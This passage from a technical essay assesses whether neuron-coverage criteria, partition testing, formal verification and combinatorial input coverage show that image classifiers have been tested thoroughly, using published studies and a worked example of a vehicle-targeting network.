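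Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on 15 networks with 2,000 seeds per run and found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each network. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left in the original picture but turned right into a guardrail when the picture was slightly darker. They also added 100 of the generated images to the training data of three digit classifiers. Retraining with these images improved accuracy by 1% to 3% more than retraining with the same number of random or adversarial images.

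These results are for the whole tool, so they don't show what coverage contributed. Pei and colleagues isolated its effect in a smaller experiment on digits, in which they switched the coverage term off by setting λ₂ to 0:

| Run | Disagreements without coverage term | Disagreements with it | Average distance from seed without it | Average distance with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 | 776 | 237.9 | 283.3 |
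| 2 | 789 | 680 | 194.6 | 253.2 |
| 3 | 734 | 658 | 170.8 | 182.7 |

The coverage term raised neuron coverage by only slightly more than one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by about 12%. Pei and colleagues accept this loss because many disagreements can have the same cause. They interpret the greater distance as greater diversity.

But the distance is measured between each generated image and its own seed, so two identical images would count as highly diverse if each was far from its seed. According to the paper, the tool could only brighten or darken the images in this experiment, so a greater distance mostly means a stronger change in brightness. The experiment therefore does not show that coverage led the tool to find more kinds of mistake.

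### Credit for the wrong thing

In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li, Ma and colleagues argue that early coverage-guided tools succeeded because they searched for adversarial examples, which a search can find with or without coverage guidance.

Testing one input per coverage item makes sense if inputs that exercise the same item behave alike. If two inputs take the same branch of a program and the code there is wrong, either may expose the error. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) restates Li and colleagues' objection that adversarial examples break this assumption, because they occur throughout the space that the criteria divide up. Any section of a neuron's range may include both inputs the network gets right and inputs it gets wrong, so one test from that section reveals little about the rest.

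Coverage criteria are too coarse for adversarial examples but too fine for ordinary mistakes. As Aghababaeyan and colleagues summarise the argument, misclassified natural inputs are thinly scattered, so coverage is unlikely to lead a tester to them.

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) claims to refute Li and colleagues with results on ordinary inputs, but it counts combinations of values in the data, not neurons. It defends this as equivalent to covering the network's input layer, which holds the data before the network has processed it. Good results with this measure are a reason to check the variety of the data, but they do not refute Li and colleagues' criticism of neuron-based criteria.

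Kim, Humbatova and colleagues observed in 2026 that most studies still judge coverage criteria by how they respond to adversarial examples. They warn that this can leave a network exposed to failures on difficult but ordinary inputs.

### Adding coverage to an attack

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested what happens when an attack also tries to raise NC. They used C&W and projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small steps like those of FGSM while keeping the total change within a limit. Their version of C&W looks for the change δ to an image x that minimises

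$$\alpha\, L(x+\delta) + \lVert\delta\rVert + \lambda \sum_{l} \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{out}_l(x+\delta),\, U\big).$$

The first term is small when the network gives the wrong answer, and the second is small when the image has barely changed. The third, which is new, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the outputs of layer l are from being equal, so reducing it makes idle neurons switch on. In a layer of two neurons, the divergence is 0.69 if one neuron produces all the output, 0.37 if the split is 90 to 10, and 0 if both produce the same amount.

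The researchers generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for eight networks: four that classify digits, two that classify CIFAR-10 photographs and two that steer a car. On average, the attacks succeeded on 65% of images without the third term, 53% with λ = 1 and 35% with λ = 100,000.

The results of Harel-Canada and colleagues suggest that raising neuron coverage (NC) does not reliably help tests detect defects. The correlation between NC and attack success was negative in about half of their 64 combinations of network, attack and threshold, and positive in about a third. For thresholds above 0, the average correlations were between −0.08 and 0.09. Their conclusion that higher coverage leads to fewer defects detected is too strong, because adding almost any second goal to an attack would make it less effective at its main one.

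The evidence on realism is more consistent. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) uses an image classifier's features to measure how much a set of altered images differs from the originals, so a higher value means less natural images. FID rose with neuron coverage in 24 of 32 combinations. In one example, a test set with 29% coverage had an FID of 0.10, while another with 33% coverage had an FID of 2.96 and visibly noisier images.

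Harel-Canada and colleagues also examined images from DeepXplore and from DeepTest, a similar tool for driving networks. Many driving scenes had turned completely white but kept their original steering angle as the correct answer. Nobody could steer by such a picture, so a network's failures on these images don't show how well it drives.

### Everything becomes an eight

Altering test images to raise coverage can also skew the network's outputs towards one class. Harel-Canada and colleagues took 30 correctly classified images of each digit and altered them to raise neuron coverage. Coverage rose to 34%, a relative increase of about 40%, and the network labelled 45% of the altered images as eights.

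Images of eights tend to activate more neurons than images of other digits, so neuron coverage is easy to raise by altering images so that the network is more likely to classify them as eights. If pictures of tanks activated the most neurons in a target classifier, the same method could turn a balanced test set into one that the classifier mostly labels "tank".

The researchers measure this skew with an evenness score. If p_c is the share of images that receive label c, and there are C labels, then

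$$E = -\frac{\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c}{\log C}.$$

The score is 1 when the network assigns all labels equally often and 0 when it assigns only one. The reported score of 0.26 for the altered digits must be an error, because one of the ten labels receives 45% of the images and the score therefore cannot fall below 0.30.

Across all the test sets, the average correlation between NC and evenness was slightly positive for both attacks, so using NC as a guide doesn't always skew the answers. Skew is still a risk that testers should check for.

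### Coverage or gradients?

*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) found that PGD uncovered more failures than the tool from *DeepHunter* (2018). That tool follows the loop described above and alters images in nine ways, including blurring, rotation and changes in contrast.

Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a larger network and with EuroSAT, a collection of 27,000 satellite images. They also added FGSM, a gradient-based method that requires less computation than PGD. FGSM and PGD again caused significantly more misclassifications than the coverage-driven methods (p < 0.001).

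The comparison favours gradients because they show which pixels to change to increase the error, whereas DeepHunter alters images at random and uses coverage only to decide which altered images to keep. Coverage may still help where gradients are unavailable, but a tester who can read every neuron's output usually has the weights too, and can calculate gradients from them.

Another experiment by Yang and colleagues is more informative because it used the same search method throughout. They generated misclassified images with DeepHunter's alterations, then retrained some networks on the images that raised coverage and others on those that did not. They compared the results on 11 measures, such as the error rate on adversarial examples, and found no statistically significant differences (p-values from 0.079 to 0.487). The images that raised coverage were not clearly more useful for retraining,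 though a small benefit could still exist.

They also retrained a network on each of a series of training sets with increasing coverage. None of the quality measures improved at every step, which confirmed an earlier result by Yan, Tao and colleagues. This is a strict test, because a measure that improved at nine of ten steps would still fail it.

One result favours DeepHunter, the coverage-driven tool. Retraining on gradient-based examples did not repair the failures DeepHunter found, and accuracy on them fell (p = 0.024). Retraining on DeepHunter's images did not repair the gradient-based failures either. The two approaches evidently find different mistakes, so testers have reason to use both.

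Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when they limited DeepHunter to changes in brightness, contrast, noise and individual pixels, so the pattern does not seem to depend on the tool's ability to rotate or blur images, which gradient-based attacks lack. Coverage guidance may partly explain it, but they did not compare DeepHunter with a version without that guidance.

### Detecting people in a crowd

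Nearly all of these experiments used networks that give one answer for a whole image. In *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) instead tested YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, which they trained to find people in photographs of crowds.

They scored it by mean average precision (mAP), which is high when a detector finds most of the people with few false alarms. An altered photograph counted as a bug if the detector's score on it was at most 60% of its score on the original, or at most 30% in a stricter version. For some detectors, the altered photograph also had to produce higher coverage than the original. The researchers added the bugs to the training data, retrained the detector and measured how much it improved.

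The table gives the average improvement relative to the original detector, in percent:

| Test images | Ordinary alterations, with coverage | Ordinary alterations, without | Adversarial alterations, with coverage | Adversarial alterations, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 26.3 | 25.9 | 26.4 | 27.2 |
| Corrupted | 36.7 | 39.3 | 35.9 | 36.4 |
| Adversarial | 60.3 | 63.5 | 63.5 | 67.2 |

Results were better without coverage in five of the six comparisons, but the differences are too small to prove that coverage does harm. Each average without coverage comes from only two detectors, which in one case improved by 58.3% and 68.6%.

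The coverage condition can only reduce the number of bugs found. Each detector's search used a fixed number of sampled photographs, so the detectors whose searches applied the condition probably had fewer new images to learn from, which may explain their slightly worse results. For a tester, this is still a drawback of using coverage, because the same number of trials yields fewer usable failures.

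Requiring higher coverage could also exclude tests that reveal important bugs. Corrupted photographs had slightly lower NC than clean ones at all three thresholds tested (2.49% against 2.55% at a threshold of 0.75, for example). Fog that hides a person may activate fewer neurons, so a tester who keeps only images with higher coverage would discard the image that reveals the failure.

### Where coverage guidance helps

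Two studies from 2026 did find a benefit. Ren and colleagues produced more adversarial texts with a combination of three criteria than with random changes, and Kim, Humbatova and colleagues found that NLC guidance nearly doubled the number of mislabelled photographs.

In both studies, the alternative to coverage was random alteration. DeepXplore and the attacks that Harel-Canada and colleagues modified already used a gradient to find mistakes, and coverage competed with it. This difference may explain why coverage helped when the alternative was random but not when the search already had a gradient. When a tester has no better guide, as with rotation and other alterations that have no usable gradient, coverage can help by keeping the search away from inputs close to those it has already tried.

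The choice of criterion matters too. In Ren and colleagues' work, neuron coverage alone barely helped. In 2025, Guo and colleagues still listed the connection between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

### Which images to label first

A military may have a million unlabelled images from a drone but only enough money to label 5,000. Guo and colleagues describe methods that use coverage to choose which ones to label. The simplest starts with the image that covers the most neurons, then repeatedly adds the image that covers the most neurons not yet covered.

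Coverage can stop rising early, and this ranking cannot order the tests that remain. Neuron coverage (NC) on LeNet-5 stopped rising after the first 1,000 test images, so it could not have ranked the other 9,000. A criterion with more items to cover would rank more images, but the weak correlations on ordinary images give little reason to expect more mistakes among the images it picked.

An uncertainty score is a simpler alternative that needs only the network's answers. If p_c is the probability that the network assigns to label c, one such score is

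$$u(x) = 1 - \max_c\, p_c(x).$$

An image with probabilities of 0.51 for "tank" and 0.49 for "lorry" scores 0.49, while one with 0.99 for "tank" scores 0.01. The tester labels the first image first, because a network that is nearly undecided is more likely to be wrong. The score directly reflects how undecided the network is about its answer, takes almost no computation, and can still rank images no matter how many the tester has already labelled.

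Ranking images by uncertainty can miss confident mistakes. If the classifier gives a lorry a 0.99 probability of being a tank, the image goes to the bottom of the list, although this may be the most dangerous kind of mistake. Selecting images by coverage could in principle find it if the lorry produced unusual neuron outputs, but could equally well miss it. A tester can protect against confident mistakes by choosing some of the images to label at random.

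### When coverage becomes the target

A high coverage figure is better evidence of thorough testing when nobody was trying to raise coverage. If a team photographs vehicles for two years in all weathers and then measures 90% coverage, the figure may reflect the variety of the pictures. But if a tool altered the pictures until coverage reached 90%, the figure mainly shows that the tool could raise coverage. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less informative once people aim for it.

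Some invented numbers show how much evidence is lost. Suppose that before seeing the figure, a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that the tests are thorough. If 90% of thorough test sets reach high coverage and only 30% of poor ones do, a high figure should raise the buyer's estimate to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 75\%.$$

Now suppose suppliers use a test generator, so that 99% of thorough test sets and 95% of poor ones reach high coverage. The same calculation gives a 51% chance that a high-coverage set is thorough, so the buyer learns almost nothing from high coverage.

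Generators can reach high coverage quickly and from few inputs. DeepXplore needed only 35 seed photographs and about 44 seconds to reach 100% NC on each of three ImageNet classifiers, not counting the fully connected layers. That result doesn't show that the tests covered varied conditions, because all 35 photographs could have been taken on the same afternoon.

Other ways of raising coverage also make tests worse, such as adding noise or making every digit look like an eight. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe another. If one neuron responds to vehicles and another to stop signs, a single picture with both covers both neurons. A tester who aims only for coverage then has no reason to try a vehicle without a stop sign, or an empty road.

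*NCCR* (2025) objects to "blindly attempting to increase Neuron Coverage" because images with the same label activate similar neurons, and no digit image in its experiments came close to activating every neuron. This is a good argument against forcing more neurons to activate for a single image, but not against collecting images of different things, which raises the coverage of the whole set without distorting any image.

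To prevent the same problem, aviation rules forbid engineers to write a test just to reach an unexecuted line. A buyer of a target classifier could ask for separate coverage figures for the original and generated photographs. Measuring the final test set with a criterion other than the one that guided the generator would help less, because many coverage criteria tend to rise together.

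## Can any structural criterion show that testing is complete?

Structural criteria sort the possible inputs into groups and require at least one test from each. Neuron coverage (NC), for instance, has one group per neuron, containing all the inputs that switch that neuron on. Full coverage could prove a network correct only if one passing test in a group guaranteed that every other input in that group would also pass. In the 1970s and 1980s, software researchers worked out the condition under which this guarantee holds, and it applies to neural networks as much as to ordinary programs.

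### When one test can stand for a group

*Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) calls a group of inputs homogeneous if the program handles all of them correctly or all of them wrongly. If every possible input belongs to a homogeneous group, one test per group shows whether the program is correct. In a mixed group, one passing test is weak evidence that the program handles the other inputs correctly.

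The idea goes back to Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, who proved that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors. Their proof requires a criterion with two properties:

- Reliability: if the program passes one test set that satisfies the criterion, it passes all such sets.
- Validity: for every error in the program, at least one test set that satisfies the criterion reveals it.

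Suppose a criterion is both valid and reliable, and the program passes one test set that satisfies it. If the program had an error, validity means it would fail some other test set that satisfies the criterion. Reliability means it would then also fail the set it passed, which is a contradiction. So the program has no error.

A reliable criterion is of little use unless it is also valid. The rule "run this one photograph and nothing else" is reliable, because only one test set satisfies it, but it misses every error that the photograph does not trigger. Researchers soon realised that no algorithm can supply a reliable and valid criterion for every program. Weyuker and Ostrand (1980), in *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains*, then refined the theory by looking at individual groups of inputs. Hamlet and Taylor call their "revealing" groups homogeneous.

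Hamlet and Taylor also worked out what perfect groups would require. Suppose we sort inputs by the answer the program gives and the answer the specification requires. Every group is then homogeneous, and the program is correct exactly when the groups in which the two answers differ are empty. But a tester cannot show that a group is empty by repeatedly failing to find a member of it. Showing this requires a proof, which would make the tests unnecessary.

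### Full coverage with a fault left in

An invented network with one input is small enough to check by hand. The input x is the length of a vehicle in metres, from 0 to 10. There are two hidden ReLU neurons,

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x-3), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, 7-x),$$

and the network answers "target" when h₁ − h₂ is positive, which happens when x exceeds 5. The correct rule is that only vehicles longer than 6 metres are targets. The network is therefore wrong about everything between 5 and 6 metres, which includes many pick-up trucks and delivery vans.

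A tester tries three lengths:

| Length | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | Network's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (off) | 6 (on) | −6 | not a target | not a target |
| 4 | 1 (on) | 3 (on) | −2 | not a target | not a target |
| 9 | 6 (on) | 0 (off) | 6 | target | target |

All three tests pass. They also cover every activation pattern, or combination of on and off neurons, that the network can produce. The only other pattern, with both neurons off, is impossible because it would require a vehicle to be at most 3 metres long and also at least 7. The fault is in the pattern with both neurons on, which includes all lengths between 3 and 7 metres. The network gets some of these lengths right and others wrong.

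Activation patterns are already a stricter standard than NC, which the 4-metre test satisfies by itself. The two NC groups, lengths above 3 and lengths below 7, overlap. Hamlet and Taylor point out that overlapping groups can be homogeneous only if they agree where they overlap, and they suggest treating each overlap as a separate group. For NC, this produces exactly the activation patterns, and it doesn't help here.

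Sign-sign coverage, the adaptation of MC/DC, doesn't help either. Going from 4 to 9 metres flips h₂ and the output but not h₁. If the tester adds a 6.5-metre vehicle, going from 1 to 6.5 metres flips h₁ and the output but not h₂. Sign-sign coverage is now 100%, and all four tests pass.

If the correct rule had been "longer than 5 metres", the network would be perfect, but its neuron outputs, its coverage and the results of these tests would be the same. All structural criteria are calculated from the network and the test inputs, without using the right answers for untested inputs. So even when a test set reaches full coverage without a failure, the correct rule could still disagree with the network on inputs that weren't tested.

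The tester can rule this out by running every possible input, or by assuming something about the right answers that the criterion does not supply. Running every input is infeasible for images, because a 28-by-28-pixel image with 256 shades of grey has 256⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸.

### Groups against random tests

Groups that fall short of proof might still find faults more often than random tests do. If a fraction θ of all inputs fail, n random tests find at least one failure with probability

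$$1 - (1-\theta)^n.$$

If the tester instead runs nᵢ tests in group i, where a fraction θᵢ of inputs fail, the probability is

$$1 - \prod_i (1-\theta_i)^{n_i}.$$

In the vehicle example, the faulty metre is a tenth of the range, so three random lengths find the fault with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. Testing one random length from each activation pattern is slightly worse, at 25%, because only the test with both neurons on can fail, and a quarter of the lengths in that pattern trigger the fault. Ten tests divided among the patterns in proportion to their size (three, four and three) find the fault with probability 68.4%, slightly better than the 65.1% for ten random lengths from the whole range.

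Hamlet and Taylor found similarly small differences in simulations. Their initial model had 25 groups of inputs, and each group had a 2% chance of failing almost always and otherwise failed less than 5% of the time. In this model, 32 random tests were as effective as one test in each of the 25 groups. When they varied the number of groups, the failure rates and how homogeneous the groups were, random testing was still at least 80% as effective as testing by group. Testing by group had a clear advantage only when the groups isolated inputs that were likely to fail.

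They considered the model's average failure rate of about 4% unrealistically high for released software, but it would be ordinary for an image classifier. The result weakens the case for criteria that count neurons, because nobody chooses a neuron's groups because they suspect the network fails there. An engineer who suspects that the classifier often misclassifies vehicles seen from behind has a better reason to group those images.

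### Finer sections

A supporter of coverage could reply that three patterns are too coarse, and that k-multisection coverage would have caught the fault. Over the full range of lengths, each neuron's output ranges from 0 to 7. With seven sections per neuron, each section is one unit wide, and h₂ lies between 1 and 2 only for vehicles between 5 and 6 metres. Any test that covers this section fails, so full coverage exposes the fault.

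The seven sections happen to line up with the faulty metre. With eight sections per neuron, each 0.875 wide, every section contains some lengths that the network gets right. One section of h₂ corresponds to lengths from 5.25 to 6.125 metres. The network gets nearly all of these wrong, but a test at 6.1 metres covers the section and passes. A tester could therefore reach 100% coverage with eight sections and see no failure.

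With 14 or more sections, each is at most half a metre wide, and at least one must lie entirely inside the faulty metre. If the fault were only a centimetre wide, the same guarantee would require 1,400 sections. To choose the number of sections, the tester would have to know the fault's width before finding it. Hamlet and Taylor note that refining the groups achieves nothing as long as one large group may still mix successes and failures.

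Narrow sections work in this example because the network has only one input. Each section of an active neuron corresponds to a range of lengths, so covering the sections means testing at regular intervals along the input. But a neuron that adds two inputs gives 10 for (10, 0), for (0, 10) and for everything on the line between them, so one test anywhere on that line covers the section containing 10. When the input is an image with thousands of pixels, very different images can give a neuron the same output.

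The tester could instead demand every combination of sections across neurons. For m neurons with k sections each, covering the neurons separately may take as few as k tests, because each test can reach a new section of every neuron at once. Joint coverage can take up to

$$k^m$$

tests. In the vehicle example with seven sections, that is 49 combinations, of which only ten can occur (not counting lengths exactly on a border), one for each metre. A network with 300 neurons and ten sections per neuron could reach 100% separate coverage with ten tests, but it has 10³⁰⁰ joint combinations.

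### How many patterns can a network produce?

Activation patterns are the coarsest kind of joint coverage because they record only whether each neuron is on or off. A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible patterns. Most of them cannot occur, just as no vehicle in the example switched off both neurons.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, estimated how many do occur. For a network with one hidden layer of m neurons, n inputs and randomly chosen weights and biases, the number is

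$$\sum_{i=0}^{n} \binom{m}{i} \approx \frac{m^n}{n!} \quad \text{when } m \text{ is much larger than } n.$$

With two neurons and one input, the sum is 1 + 2 = 3, the number of patterns in the vehicle example. Hanin and Rolnick argue that networks with any number of layers have, on average, no more patterns than this sum. For 300 neurons and five inputs, the estimate is 300⁵/120, or about 2 × 10¹⁰.

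They also counted patterns while networks were learning to recognise digits. Counting across all possible images would have been impossible, so they counted within flat two-dimensional slices through the space of images. The count started at about half the square of the number of neurons and changed little during training. A network with 60 neurons would have about 1,800 patterns in a slice, compared with 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, conceivable ones.

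Twenty billion patterns is far fewer than 10⁹⁰, but testing each one once would still take more than six years at a hundred tests a second, and someone would have to supply the correct answer for each test. The estimate is also an average over random networks, so a particular trained network may have more patterns. The theorem behind the estimate does not cover networks that reuse the same weights in several places, as the convolutional layers of image classifiers do.

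The number of inputs matters even more. If a network has no more neurons than inputs, the bound rises back to 2ⁿ, where n is the number of neurons. The digit classifier in the DeepCT experiment had 316 hidden neurons and took images of 784 pixels, so the bound is about 10⁹⁵. Real images are a small fraction of possible pixel combinations and presumably produce far fewer patterns, but nobody knows how many.

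Nobody can calculate a meaningful coverage percentage without knowing how many patterns can occur, and a tester would have to find them all to know that. Suppose the tester reached all twenty billion patterns in the network with 300 neurons and five inputs. Coverage measured against 2³⁰⁰ would still be a percentage with its first non-zero digit in the 79th decimal place.

### Proving a property for every input

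Within one activation pattern, a ReLU network is a single linear formula. Between 3 and 7 metres, for example, the vehicle network calculates

$$h_1 - h_2 = (x-3) - (7-x) = 2x - 10.$$

Formal verification uses this simplicity to check infinitely many inputs at once. An engineer states a property, such as "no vehicle of 6 metres or less gets the label 'target'". A verification tool then tries to prove it for every input or to find an input that violates it. A common method calculates limits on each neuron's output and splits the problem wherever the limits are too loose:

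1. For lengths from 0 to 6, h₁ lies between 0 and 3 and h₂ between 1 and 7. The difference h₁ − h₂ therefore lies between −7 and 2. It might be positive, so the question is still open.
2. The tool splits the range at 5. For lengths from 0 to 5, h₁ is at most 2 and h₂ at least 2, so the difference cannot be positive. This proves the property for all these lengths.
3. For lengths from 5 to 6, the difference lies between 0 and 2. The tool tries 5.5 metres and gets 2.5 − 1.5 = 1, so the network says "target". The property is false, and 5.5 is a counterexample.

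Three passing tests missed this fault. The best tools for larger networks use the same principle, but they calculate tighter limits and can split a problem into separate cases for a neuron being "on" or "off".

A standard benchmark for these tools is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft. Researchers defined ten properties for these networks. Checking four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each makes 186 problems. Early attempts took between seconds and days per problem, and some never finished.

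Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools now resolve all 186 properties with a limit of 116 seconds each. The tools proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. For networks of this size, verification can therefore establish whether a property holds on the inputs between the tests, without anyone running twenty billion tests. Engineers could not have learned from a 100% coverage figure which of the 186 properties hold.

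### Where verification stops

Verification of image networks is less complete. On two sets of 200 problems with classifiers of small photographs, the best tools in the competition solved 80% and 89%. The benchmark organisers had already removed the easiest problems. Size alone does not always prevent verification. One tool solved all 18 problems for VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, although some let only a single pixel vary.

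The competition also included an object detector, the kind of network a weapon would need to search a landscape. The best tool solved about 92% of the problems, but the detector was a much reduced version of YOLOv2 that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels.

The property to be checked can also be hard to state. ACAS Xu has five inputs with a physical meaning, so engineers can write down what the network should do in a whole region of the sky. Nobody can write a formula for all the images that show a tank, so researchers usually check only that the label of one photograph stays the same when no pixel changes by more than a small amount.

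In the report by Ladner and colleagues, one classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs labelled 85.4% of its 10,000 test images correctly. For 60.3% of the images, a tool proved that the label stays correct when each pixel changes by up to 2/255 of the brightness range, a change few people would notice. For another 14.3%, the tool had produced no result after 1,000 seconds. A proof for one photograph doesn't apply to a photograph of the same vehicle from another angle.

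Engineers can get around this by attaching a second network that generates images. One benchmark puts such a network in front of a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. Nine tools solved all 60 problems, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. The proofs cover every image the generator can produce within the tested ranges, but not conditions it cannot depict.

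Verification tools can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition returned at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample. The overall winner had one such failure, and an unfinished newcomer had 955. On 200 problems with small vision transformers, one tool claimed 200 proofs and the overall winner claimed 123. No tool produced a counterexample, but the people who set these problems had removed most images with known adversarial examples, and warn that the set may not expose false proofs. Ladner and colleagues list proofs that others can check as a longer-term goal for the competition.

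Rounding causes a smaller problem, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic but computers round. At exactly 5 metres, the vehicle network calculates 0 and outputs "not a target", and a rounding error of a ten-millionth could change this to "target". The competition fixed the software version and the tolerance to make borderline results repeatable, but its organisers concede that such cases may still give different results elsewhere.

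### What nobody put in

Suppose a car towing a trailer measures 8 metres, and the buyer never wanted the weapon to attack cars with trailers. The vehicle network calculates h₁ = 5 and h₂ = 0 and outputs "target". A tank of the same length produces the same neuron outputs. Counting neurons, sections, patterns or paths could not reveal that the trailer was untested, because nothing inside the network corresponds to trailers. Verification would find the mistake only if somebody had thought to state a property about trailers, and they couldn't state one without adding another input to the network.

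Programmers call such mistakes faults of omission. Hamlet and Taylor describe missing logic as the most common mistake programmers make, and recommend forming test groups from the specification to find it. For example, if a programmer leaves the confirmation check out of the release rule, the code has only one condition, "authorised", and the two decision-coverage tests that missed this fault in the first section give it 100% MC/DC. The three MC/DC tests caught the fault because they came from the correct rule, which has two conditions.

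Ostrand and Balcer's method in *The Category-Partition Method for Specifying and Generating Functional Tests* therefore starts from the specification. A test engineer analyses what the system should do and writes formal test specifications, which a tool turns into test descriptions. If the specification mentions target confirmation, the tester has a reason to vary it even when the code ignores it.

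A neural network's training data partly serves as its specification, and it can have gaps too. Suppose a target classifier was trained only on summer photographs. A picture of a tank in snow might push some neurons above their training range, which would raise boundary coverage or produce a high surprise score, but only if the tester already has such a picture. Without one, the coverage tool might report that neuron 212 has never exceeded its training maximum, and no one could tell from this that the tests need snow.

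If the training data contained no snow, nothing would have led the network to develop a neuron for it, so the tests could also reach 100% coverage without including any snow. Testers could notice that gap by checking a list of operating conditions, but only if the list's writers had thought to include snow.

### The best case for a structural criterion

The most defensible choice would be activation patterns in a ReLU network with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu. All inputs with the same pattern go through the same linear formula, so a test exercises the very calculation that its neighbours receive. NC has no such justification, because inputs that switch on the same neuron may have nothing else in common. For full pattern coverage to prove the network correct, the tester would have to assume that

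- the tests reach every pattern that can occur in use,
- the network is right about all inputs in a pattern or wrong about all of them,
- the tester knows the right answer for each test, and
- the specification and the network's inputs include everything that matters to the right answer.

The assumption that no pattern mixes right and wrong answers is the hardest to defend. A classifier has to switch from one answer to another somewhere, and it usually does so inside a pattern, as the vehicle network does at 5 metres. In such a pattern, the assumption holds only if the network switches in exactly the right place (or gives every answer the wrong way round). One passing test cannot show that the switch is in the right place. Counting the network's answer as part of the pattern doesn't help, because the vehicles between 5 and 7 metres would then form a group with the answer "target", and half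 of them are not targets.

The assumption is more reasonable away from the switch, and engineers can sometimes replace part of it with a proof. In the vehicle network, h₁ − h₂ changes by at most 2 for each metre of length. At 4 metres it is −2, so it cannot become positive between 3 and 5 metres, and the network must output "not a target" throughout that interval. If an expert also confirms that no target is that short, the output is correct for the whole interval. The test at 4 metres then represents the whole interval because of the proof and the expert's knowledge, whether or not anyone measured coverage.

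## What do coverage of input conditions, seeded faults and failure statistics show instead?

Testers can also check which operating conditions the tests include, seed defects to see whether the tests detect them, or estimate how often the component fails in use. None of these proves that testing is complete, but each supports a more useful claim than "the tests covered 98% of the neurons".

| Evidence | What a good result supports | What the tester has to assume |
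|---|---|---|
| Input-space coverage | The tests include every listed condition, or every combination of a few of them | The list contains every condition that matters, and failures do not depend on larger combinations |
| Mutation testing | The tests would notice the defects that somebody seeded | Real defects resemble the seeded ones |
| Failure statistics | The component fails in less than a stated share of uses | The trials are independent and resemble actual use |

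### Counting pairs of conditions

NIST accepts that some structural coverage measures are relevant but calls them "terribly inadequate" for many problems with autonomous systems on its project page *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems CT4AIES*, last updated in July 2025. It wants testers to measure the input space instead. NIST is developing this alternative with Virginia Tech, so it is not a neutral judge, but the weak correlations in the experiments on neuron coverage are consistent with its criticism.

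Their method starts with a list of factors, such as time of day or weather, and the values that each can take. Combinatorial coverage, or t-way coverage, is the share of all possible combinations of values for any t factors that occur in at least one test:

$$CC_t = \frac{\text{combinations of } t \text{ values that occur in the data}}{\text{combinations of } t \text{ values that are possible}}.$$

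Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, illustrate it with four animals:

| Animal | Hair | Live birth | Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | no | yes | ocean |
| Wolf | yes | yes | woods |
| Otter | yes | yes | ocean |
| Owl | no | no | woods |

Three two-valued factors form three pairs with four settings each, or 12 settings. The animals in the table cover ten of them, so two-way coverage is 83%. The two missing settings are a hairy animal that lays eggs and an ocean animal that lays eggs. A tester can see from these gaps what to look for, in this case a platypus and a fish, which an idle neuron would not show.

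Now suppose a target classifier has to work under ten conditions, each either present or absent. They form 45 pairs with 180 settings. Six tests are enough to cover all 180:

| Test | Conditions present (all others absent) |
|---|---|
| 1 | all ten |
| 2 | night, snow, fog, smoke |
| 3 | night, camouflage net, long range, rear view |
| 4 | snow, camouflage net, moving vehicle, partly hidden |
| 5 | fog, long range, moving vehicle, civilian traffic |
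| 6 | smoke, rear view, partly hidden, civilian traffic |

The first test has every condition present, so it covers both conditions of any pair occurring together. Each condition also appears in two of the other five tests, and no two conditions appear in the same two. Night, for example, appears in tests 2 and 3, and snow in tests 2 and 4. Each condition in a pair therefore occurs in at least one test without the other. At most four of the five tests contain either condition, so at least one has neither.

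The six tests reach 100% two-way coverage but leave 1,018 of the 1,024 full combinations untried, including an ordinary vehicle in daylight with none of the ten conditions. Night and snow occur together only in tests 1 and 2, which also have fog and smoke, so no test has snow on a clear night. Measuring three-way coverage would reveal this gap. The six tests cover 660 of the 960 possible three-way settings, or 69%.

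Stopping at pairs is therefore safe only if no failure depends on three or more conditions. That assumption, like DeepCT's choice of small groups of neurons, comes from experience with configurable software. A classifier that handles snow by day and bare ground at night may still fail on a clear snowy night.

One photograph per setting is also weak evidence, because the classifier can be right on some photographs in a setting and wrong on others, just as it can for inputs that share an activation pattern. Lanus and Freeman acknowledge that the early measures record only whether a combination occurs, although how often it occurs affects what a network learns. If the classifier fails test 1, any of 45 pairs could be the cause, or a netted vehicle may simply be impossible to see through fog and smoke at night.

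### Comparing the training data with the field

The same counting can compare two datasets. Set difference coverage is the share of combinations in dataset A that never occur in dataset B. If A comes from the place where the military will use the classifier and B is the training data, this is the share of combinations in the new setting that are missing from the training data.

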